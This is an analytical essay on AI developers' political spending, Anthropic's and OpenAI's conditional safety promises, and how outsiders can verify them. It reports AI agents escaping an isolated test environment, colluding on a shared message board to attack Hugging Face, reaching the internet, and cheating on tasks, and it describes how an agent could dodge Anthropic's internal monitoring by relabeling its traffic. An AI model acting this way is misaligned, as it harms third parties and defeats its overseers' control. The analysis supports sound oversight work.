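Experiments suggest that political ads have small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed 49 ads, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign, to randomly chosen people in 59 experiments. On average, an ad changed support for a candidate by about 0.7 percentage points. If 0.7% of voters switch sides, the gap between two candidates changes by 1.4 points. Leading the Future's three losing Republicans were behind by 3.3 to 5.8 points, so ads of normal strength could not have closed those gaps. Their defeats therefore don't show that voters punished them for accepting AI money.

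Those experiments tested candidates' ads, which may work differently from a company's messages about AI. People have strong loyalties to parties but often weaker opinions about technology, so a company might find them easier to persuade. But they also have good reason to distrust a company that is selling something.

### Does business lose when the public is watching?

The ballot measures fit Culpepper's theory well. Voters understood the question, cared about the answer and almost everywhere rejected what the industry wanted. The candidate races support the theory only weakly. None shows developers' money overcoming strong public feeling about AI, which would have counted against the theory, but a Democratic wave would have produced much the same results even if nobody had cared about AI.

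The network Anthropic funds wanted stronger rules, as most of the public did, and many of the candidates it backed won. The result was good for Anthropic, but it is unclear whether Anthropic caused it.

To find out whether company messages work, researchers could run a developer's ads about data centers in randomly chosen towns, then compare opinion there with opinion in similar towns that did not see them. In October, Democrats spent $4 million on ads to test the backlash against AI in four swing House districts (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). Measuring the effect of those ads would also require similar districts, chosen at random, where Democrats ran none.

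Deterrence is harder to study because it depends on what legislators privately fear. Once the new Congress votes on strict AI bills in 2027, researchers could compare the votes of members who narrowly survived a well-funded primary with those of otherwise similar members who faced no such threat. They should also compare the two groups' votes on other kinds of regulation, since members in close races may be more cautious about everything. If the threatened members are more cautious only about AI bills, Leading the Future's spending influenced legislators even where its candidates lost.

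## What is a promise worth when its maker can affect the conditions?

A developer's political spending can help elect candidates friendly to it. It can also change the laws that bind its competitors, and some of the developer's safety promises depend on what those competitors do.

The maker of a conditional promise usually has little influence over the condition. An employer who promises a bonus if the national economy grows by 3%, for example, can't do much about the economy.

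### Anthropic's three scenarios

An appendix to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists three situations in which the company will do more because of its competitors. The first two involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could do the work of all Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
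|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
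| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two promises don't commit Anthropic to delay if a careless rival is a few months behind, because Anthropic would then have no clear lead and not all its competitors would be careful. This is the situation that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

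The word "all" also makes the second promise less likely to apply as the field grows. If Anthropic has four such competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of making a convincing case for safety, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41%. With eight competitors, the chance is 17%.

Uncertainty also weakens the promises, because they take effect only once Anthropic has good evidence. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information and will have to use its "best judgment". A company that didn't look closely at its rivals' safeguards would never find strong evidence that those safeguards were good.

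Anthropic has partly guarded against this. If it decides that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk from other developers, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to encourage regulation. This is useful because a company that blames its rivals then has to say whether it tried to get the industry regulated.

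Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally make the final decision on a Risk Report and any release that depends on it. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trustees are the most independent of these decision-makers because they have no financial stake in Anthropic, but much of what they know comes from the company's briefings.

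Anthropic also decides what "highly capable" means. In July 2026 it clarified the part of the definition about the pace of progress. If AI progress would otherwise have slowed to half its usual pace, and AI research assistants kept it at the usual pace, the assistants would have doubled it. Anthropic says this would not meet the definition, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend isn't that. The reason is sensible, but Anthropic still resolved a doubt about its own threshold in the direction that makes its promises apply later.

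### The older escape clause

Before February 2026, Anthropic's promise to pause applied from the start, but Anthropic could relax it if rivals were careless. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might "revise away key commitments" if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

Anthropic had always had the power to replace the whole policy, and it eventually did so instead of using this exception. Under the current version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. None of this requires a competitor to act first. The power to rewrite a voluntary policy therefore gives a company more freedom to drop its commitments than any clause about competitors does.

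### OpenAI's permission to adjust

OpenAI's clause is closer to Anthropic's old exception than to its new scenarios. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would:

1. rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed
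2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment
3. assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
4. keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's

OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that something has changed, so uncertainty favors safety here. Outsiders can also observe a competitor's release much more easily than its future plans, which Anthropic's first two scenarios partly depend on. If OpenAI keeps its promise to acknowledge an adjustment, it can't weaken its safeguards quietly.

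The last two conditions are less demanding than they look. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop only 50. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 60 and still be more protective than the rival. It would then have to argue that letting 40 requests through instead of 1 didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. That argument gets easier to make as the rival's filters get worse, because people OpenAI refused could get their answers from the rival anyway.

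OpenAI judges all of this itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside experts may advise, but they have no vote on whether a competitor's conduct justifies an adjustment.

### Two ways to make a promise cheaper

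A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why these conditions might tempt a company to lobby. A developer has promised to pause when its model becomes dangerous, unless its rivals are careless. Pausing would cost it 10, with 7 from customers leaving for rivals and 3 from delayed revenue. There is a 40% chance that the promise lapses because of what rivals do, which leaves a 60% chance that the company has to pause, so the expected cost is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

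| What the company does | Chance that it has to pause | Cost of pausing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| Lobbies successfully to keep its rivals unregulated | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Lobbies successfully for a rule that binds its rivals too | 100% | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, lobbying raises the chance that the promise lapses from 40% to 70%, which halves the expected cost. In the third row, rivals have to pause too, so the company keeps its customers and loses only the 3 from late revenue. The promise never lapses, yet the expected cost is the same as in the second row.

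The two kinds of lobbying are equally good for the company but very different for everyone else, because the company pauses less than a third of the time in one case and always in the other. We can't predict which kind a company will choose just from knowing that it follows its own interests, so we have to look at what it lobbies for.

The tie depends on both kinds of lobbying succeeding. If the binding rule has only a 50% chance of passing, and failure leaves the company where it started, the expected cost of trying is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5. A company that cared only about money would then prefer to lobby to keep its rivals unregulated, if that lobbying was sure to succeed. Blocking a bill is often easier than passing one, which gives such a company a reason to choose the option that is worse for the public.

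### What the companies have lobbied for

If Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to escape their promises, we would expect them to oppose rules that force competitors to be careful. Their positions on such rules have been mixed so far.

| Position | Likely effect on the company's own promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic wants a regulator that can block releases (June 2026) | Would bind rivals too, so a delay would cost Anthropic less |
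| Anthropic circulates a weak draft bill (October 2026) | Would do less to bind rivals, so a delay would stay expensive |
| Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports (from 2025) | Could lengthen its lead over Chinese developers, which makes its promise for when it is ahead more likely to apply |
| OpenAI proposes a federal evaluator that can't block releases (June 2026) | Would leave rivals freer to release risky models, which could let OpenAI adjust its own requirements |
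| OpenAI asks for mandatory national safety rules (September 2026) | Would bind rivals if the rules were strict |

OpenAI has moved toward stricter rules since June. In September, it asked for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and said it should put safety standards ahead of capability growth when it couldn't have both. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also called for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives. OpenAI then proposed common limits on training.

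Anthropic's position on chips serves both its commercial interests and its safety promise. Weaker Chinese competition would help its business and make it harder for Anthropic to say that a rival was too close for it to delay. We can't tell which effect matters more to the company, but either way the promise would be more likely to apply.

A company's public positions are only part of the evidence, because it can safely ask for a strict rule that it expects to fail. Political donations and private drafts reveal more about what it wants. OpenAI's president gave $25 million to a network that wants light regulation, and Anthropic's most detailed legislative text of the year was its weak draft. Comparing a company's lobbying before and after one of its models approaches a dangerous threshold would be especially useful. The company gains most from letting its safety commitment lapse at that point,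 so a sudden change of position would be hard to attribute to principle.

### When breaking a promise pays

Even when the conditions hold, a company may be tempted to break its word. A company that considers only its own interests will keep a promise when the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is greater than what it would lose by keeping it.

Conditions make it harder to catch a company breaking its promise. Suppose that outsiders have an 80% chance of noticing that a developer didn't pause, and that the penalty is 20. If the promise is unconditional, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 20 = 16, which is more than the 10 the company would lose by pausing, so it pauses. If the promise is conditional, outsiders also have to show that the condition held, for example that the company had clear evidence of its lead. If they can do that only half the time, the expected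 penalty falls to 8, so the company does better by breaking the promise.

A law that binds every developer removes the condition, which raises the expected penalty back to 16, and also cuts the cost of pausing to 3. A company that wants the public to believe its promises therefore has a good reason to support such a law.

The fines in current laws are usually too small to deter a developer from breaking a promise. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost the developer $1 billion under a flexible compute contract and $4 billion under a fixed one. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial by comparison, even if the state is certain to find out. The EU's maximum is much larger, at 3% of annual revenue. For a developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, that is about $2 billion. If the delay costs $1 billion, this fine is enough as long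 as the chance of detection is above 49%. If the delay costs $4 billion, the fine is too small even when detection is certain. It would also apply only if the promise was part of a duty under the AI Act.

Most of the penalty for breaking a voluntary promise has to come from customers, investors, employees and the press. When a company openly rewrites a promise, they can all see the change, so the penalty depends only on how much they mind. Anthropic lost some trust when it dropped its promise to pause, but investors still bought its shares in November.

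Applying this calculation to everyone is too cynical. Executives may keep a promise because they believe in it, and researchers may resign if the company breaks it. Those possibilities give a promise some value that no fine can provide, but outsiders can't easily measure them, so the best evidence is what a company does when keeping a promise goes against its interests.

### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI faced this test in the summer of 2026. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, some of its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had "critical" cyber capabilities.

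The top risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is called Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

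Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

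The large run restarted on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that Astra was indeed Critical but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI planned to limit access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

OpenAI then made two more decisions that set back its own work. Its pause from September 20 to October 1 came after a model in training managed to reach the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

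### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a figure for only one measure, the software that now monitors the most capable models for signs of unauthorized behavior during much of their training and testing. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called the computing power used for monitoring "a fifth of the machine". That overstates it, because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything it does with its chips. If the monitored activity took up 30% of a company's computing power, and monitoring added a fifth to that, the total would rise by 6%. That is still a lot, since switching off all the company's chips for two weeks would lose only about 4% of a year's computing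 power.

OpenAI accepted these costs without waiting for its rivals, so a large developer can sustain permanent monitoring as well as short pauses despite competition.

It is less clear that OpenAI would accept a long pause, or one for the sake of people outside the company. The July incident damaged OpenAI as well as Hugging Face, since the models also compromised some of OpenAI's research systems. A company has much stronger selfish reasons to stop its models from attacking it than to withhold a model that could help a terrorist, particularly if a rival offers the same help. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened controls in June as its models approached the top biology threshold, but tighter controls are usually much less of a sacrifice than a pause.

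### Did the promise cause the pause?

OpenAI might have slowed down after the break-in even if it had never published a framework. Although it told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune, it wrote two weeks later that it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its systems. The incident therefore probably explains much of the two-week pause.

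The stricter treatment of Astra is better evidence for the framework, because Astra was not involved in the break-in. On the day OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, it began requiring monitoring whenever the model used tools, not just during reinforcement learning and evaluations. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra and to other cyber work. The level of the threshold seems to have affected what OpenAI did, although the company might have been cautious with such a capable model even without a threshold.

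OpenAI also deserves credit for acting before it was sure. It announced its suspicion that Astra was Critical more than three weeks before confirming it, whereas Karnofsky had felt pressure at Anthropic to conclude that models fell below a threshold that would bring burdensome requirements. But OpenAI confirmed the rating and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. It never publicly said that a model was definitely Critical and that its safeguards were inadequate, which is when the promise to halt would have been hardest to interpret generously.

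The framework did much less to prevent the July break-in. 日本時事新聞 reported that the main model involved was an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated Sol one level below Critical. According to Constantin, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. A promise that takes effect only at a threshold can't help if the company misjudges the model, or if a model below the threshold is already dangerous.

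### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's framework relies on staff who are willing to report unwelcome results, so it matters who they are and whom they answer to. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed safeguards against them, was disbanded only weeks after the break-in. According to the report, as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

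OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added OpenAI's reply. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

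The two accounts could describe the same arrangement, and its effects matter more than whether we say the team still exists. Specialists inside other teams may notice problems earlier because they work closely with the people building the models. They may also find it harder to oppose a release that their colleagues want. They could miss a danger that comes from a combination of abilities, such as a model that can both improve itself and carry out cyberattacks, unless someone assesses those abilities together. Jain may do this, but one executive is a weaker check than a team with its own leader and staff.

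If the change was meant to prevent awkward findings, it didn't work at first. About a week after the reported breakup, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, and in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Those decisions are better evidence of the change's effect than an organization chart is, but they came soon after an embarrassing incident, when everyone at the company had reason to be careful. A harder test would be a year without incidents in which the specialists found a problem that only they could detect. It would also help to know whether the number of people doing this work, and their share of computing power, rose or fell after July.

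### What the rewritten framework should settle

OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and has since explained parts of its new approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

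OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, explains how the company's safeguards differ between research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI is prepared to stop training or skip a release if the evidence for safety falls short. The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them, so people inside OpenAI still judge whether the evidence is good enough. The paper does not appear to replace the April 2025 framework, which allows OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements.

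If OpenAI keeps that permission, it could make the permission harder to abuse by letting someone outside the company decide whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. It could also compare any weaker safeguards with its own previous ones, so that a careless rival doesn't lower the standard for everyone.

A more ambitious change would be for a developer to promise that if it lobbies against a law requiring comparable safeguards from its rivals, it will not use their lack of safeguards as an excuse to let its own promise lapse for the next two years. In the numerical example, a company that lobbied to keep its rivals unregulated would then bear the full cost of 10. Doing nothing would cost it 6 and a binding rule would cost it 3, so it would be better off with the rule.

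Developers would object that some safety bills are badly written and that they should be free to say so. That is fair, so the promise would need an exception for a company that publicly supported an equally strict alternative. Someone other than the company should decide whether the alternative is as strict.

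## What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can easily see whether OpenAI has published a framework or released a model, but they have much more trouble seeing how closely a company watches the models it uses internally. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came mostly from such a model.

External review, in which outsiders examine a company's safety claims, ranges from invited visits to lawsuits. Five questions help compare the kinds: who chooses the examiner, who pays, who sets the criteria, what the examiner may see, and who decides what to publish. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) uses similar questions and adds whether the examiner can repeat the test later. It examines Kenya's part in a joint exercise to test AI agents and finds that the participants were credited as co-authors but had no documented right to rerun the tests.

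In this table, "shared" means that the developer and someone else both have a say.

| Check | Choice of examiner | Payment | Criteria | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Shared | Others | Shared | Developer | Shared |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | Developer | Shared | Shared | Developer | Shared |
| Incident reports to states | Developer | Developer | Shared | Developer | Others |
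| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Gray Swan's public tests | Others | Others | Others | Developer | Others |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Others | Others | Others | Shared | Shared |
| Securities filings | Developer | Developer | Others | Developer | Shared |

The developer has at least some control over access in every row. Examiners usually see little unless they have been invited.

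### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions so important that readers of the public version can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. Its chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or trust can each decide that the redactions are that important.

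The trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026, but it did not request one for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic says that no well-established organizations do this kind of work yet. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organizations by promising to hire them.

When a review is required, the terms are fairly good. Anthropic picks the reviewer, but the trust must approve the choice. The reviewer sees almost everything and may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. The main weakness is timing. The reviewer has 30 days to comment but may receive the report up to a week after the board does, when the chief executive has already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

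Anthropic has also invited reviews that its policy didn't require. In March, METR examined Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR kept that assessment in an updated version that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes.

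METR's finding shows that an invited reviewer can publish criticism the company doesn't welcome. It doesn't show that the models were dangerous, because a bad argument for their safety could still have reached the right conclusion.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. The nonprofits found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

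METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about its terms. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and answered seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. The scope excluded the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation, and its plans to prevent another attack.

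The researchers couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught one.

METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private report. METR states that it noted in the public report any other removals that were important to its conclusions.

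METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The prospect of future invitations may have been a stronger influence. METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader wrote that nobody should call the report independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back when their data turned out to be incomplete. Both points are fair. The report draws on more than 70,000 messages and files, so it is good evidence of what the agents did, but whether OpenAI responded well was outside its scope.

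OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen that account beforehand and did not check its claims, so neither document confirms the other.

### Reports and audits required by law

State laws require developers to report serious incidents, but the developer is usually the first to decide whether something counts as one. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, staff investigate a possible incident, decide whether any law requires a report, and send one if so.

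It can be hard to judge whether an incident must be reported under SB 53. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such behavior. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company while taking a test of hacking skill, but the test wasn't designed to make them do that. A lawyer could probably argue either way about whether SB 53 covered the attack.

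The public will not see most of what companies report. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. The summary could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which companies kept their promises.

Illinois will require large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they comply with its law. The developer therefore chooses and pays the auditor. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but in the United States a public board inspects the accounting firms and can punish them for poor work. No equivalent board oversees AI auditors yet.

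California has started to build a system for independently verifying AI developers' safety. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 813, a law from September 2026 under which a state agency will approve evaluators that show expertise and independence. But the law doesn't require any developer to use an approved evaluator. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an organization licensed through the Commerce Department.

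Kalkar and colleagues worry that all these plans focus on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. They want evaluators to examine ordinary uses too, such as software that screens job applicants, and to limit each finding to the version and setting they tested. Several members of the group work for organizations that evaluate AI, so they would benefit from a larger market for evaluations, but their point about versions is clearly right because an audit of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

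### Checks that need no invitation

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly tracks how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Gray Swan chose the scenarios and didn't need anyone's approval to publish the results, even bad ones. A developer that did well can therefore cite a score it didn't produce itself. But Gray Swan can test only models that the public can use, so its tracker wouldn't have covered the internal model behind most of the July attack. Developers could also train their models on similar scenarios, as they can with benchmarks.

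A lawsuit can reveal more about what happens inside a company. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge will settle disputes about what OpenAI must hand over. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon has already revealed many details of a contract negotiation that would normally have stayed private.

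Lawsuits are slow, however, and usually start after something has gone wrong. OpenAI can ask the judge to seal trade secrets, or it can settle before most of the evidence comes out. For now, the state's claims are only allegations.

Securities filings also contain information that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. Outsiders know when Anthropic can cancel its largest compute contracts because the company had to tell investors. Companies can be liable for misleading investors about important facts, which gives them a good reason to be accurate. But the accountants who check the financial statements don't check the safety tests, and a company can warn in a filing that a model might cause harm without revealing how well the safeguards work.

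### What makes an evaluator independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluation, known as AEF-1. According to Dave and colleagues, these conditions cover model access, pay that depends on the result, and the recusal of people with conflicts of interest. Access matters because evaluators can't draw firm conclusions about a model they can barely use. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people make biological weapons, says it follows principles that expand on the standard.

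METR took no fee from OpenAI, which favored its independence, but it had poor access to the most important model. Its case also suggests that rules about pay aren't enough, because an evaluator that refuses all payment can still fear that the developer won't work with it again after a harsh report. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by ruling out reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies. That would exclude some of the most experienced specialists if they had no other source of income.

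Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year, $2 million of it from one developer. A harsh report could cost it 40% of its income. If a fund paid for the same work, and the developer had no say in who received the money, a harsh report would put much less of that income at risk.

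Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund. The Forum's board is made up of company representatives, so someone else would have to award the contracts. The evaluator would still need the developer to give it access.

### Grading companies on their promises

Researchers have tried to work out from public documents whether companies keep their word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric for the eight commitments that companies made from 2023 on to score 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

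A zero means the company disclosed nothing that earned a point, though it may still have had security. Scoring this way is reasonable for grading openness, but it can greatly understate how many promises a company keeps. Suppose a company makes 20 promises, and outsiders can see that it kept 8 and broke 2. Its score is 40% if we count the 10 we can't check as failures, and 80% if we leave them out.

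*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades what 12 companies promise in their frameworks, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores range from 8% to 35%. OpenAI's framework, for example, scored 25% on having outsiders repeat the company's tests, because it promised only to "work with" third parties in some cases.

OpenAI's framework did better on transparency about test results, scoring 64%. Sharing results with the relevant people made up 85% of that grade. The framework scored 75% on sharing, which accounts for the whole 64% (0.85 × 75% is about 64%), so it earned nothing on the other 15%. It lost points on sharing because it didn't commit OpenAI to alerting anyone if a model reached the Critical level. Yet in August 2026 OpenAI publicly announced that Astra might be Critical. A score based on a framework's text doesn't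 measure the company's behavior, which can be better or worse than the framework requires.

Anthropic's annual compliance review comes closer to checking conduct, because an outside party examines whether the company followed its own policy. But Anthropic commissions the review, and it covers procedures rather than results. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time without checking whether the report was right.

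### Checking one promise

Anthropic promises that its filters against chemical and biological weapons will stay at least as robust as the first version, Constitutional Classifiers. This is one of its firmest commitments because it doesn't depend on what competitors do.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | Anyone with an account can try the filters, but Anthropic chooses who sees more |
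| Who pays? | Outside testers pay their own costs, though Anthropic offers rewards for reporting flaws |
| Who sets the criteria? | Anthropic, which made its own earlier filters the standard |
| What may the examiner see? | Outsiders see answers and refusals, while Anthropic also has the old filters and records of attacks |
| Who may publish? | Outsiders may, though a working method of getting past the filters could be too dangerous to print |

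Outsiders can verify that the filters exist and that they block many dangerous questions. They have to take Anthropic's word that today's filters are as strong as the first ones, because a proper comparison would mean trying the same attacks on both versions. They also have to rely on Anthropic's own reports of how many customers have exemptions and how carefully it checks them.

Nobody can know whether someone has found a way past the filters and kept it secret. Suppose testers try 500 attacks and none works. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of similar attacks would succeed. A group that tried 1,000 similar attacks might still get through up to six times, and a new kind of attack might work much more often.

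An outside evaluator with access to both sets of filters could settle the comparison in a few weeks without publishing any of the attacks. Anthropic's policy doesn't currently require such an evaluation.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to limit access besides the fear of losing trade secrets to rivals. Outsiders might find something embarrassing, or receive documents that a court could order them to disclose. Staff who answer an evaluator's questions also have less time for their own work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) therefore supports outside assessments "where appropriate".

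*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) replies to most of these concerns. It recommends giving evaluators the kind of access employees have, usually inside the company's offices. Working on site can be safer than sending sensitive material elsewhere, because the company can supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, and limit what they take home. A contract can also stop them from joining a rival for a time. Inspectors already work on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat factories.

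In March, a pilot at Anthropic gave a METR researcher this kind of access. The researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The system checked only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could avoid monitoring entirely by changing one setting to relabel its traffic. Someone testing Claude from outside could hardly have found this weakness.

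Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove sensitive details from the evaluator's report before publication, but not findings that merely look bad. The evaluator would control the text and tell readers whether any cuts affected its conclusions. METR came close to this in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, for which it tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says it needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public evidence, but that they "had no editorial control".

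The legal worry is harder to answer. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing on procedures in advance, but a contract can't stop a judge from ordering disclosure. Legislators could protect documents that companies share with evaluators, though this might hide evidence from people harmed by an AI system. A sensible compromise would protect the evaluator's notes but not the company's original records.

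### The most useful missing check

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators work inside their offices, but there is still no examiner that the developer didn't choose and can't dismiss. If legislators could give such an examiner only one power, the best would probably be the power to read a random sample of the developer's internal incident records.

Incident reporting laws currently let developers judge which incidents to report. An outside examiner could test that judgment by reading a random sample of the unreported ones. Suppose a company records 1,000 incidents in a year and reports 5 to the state, but should have reported 20 of the others. An examiner who reads 100 of the unreported incidents has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of those 20. Because the company couldn't predict which records the examiner would read, it would have a strong reason to report borderline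 cases. A higher chance of discovery would also raise the expected penalty for breaking a promise.

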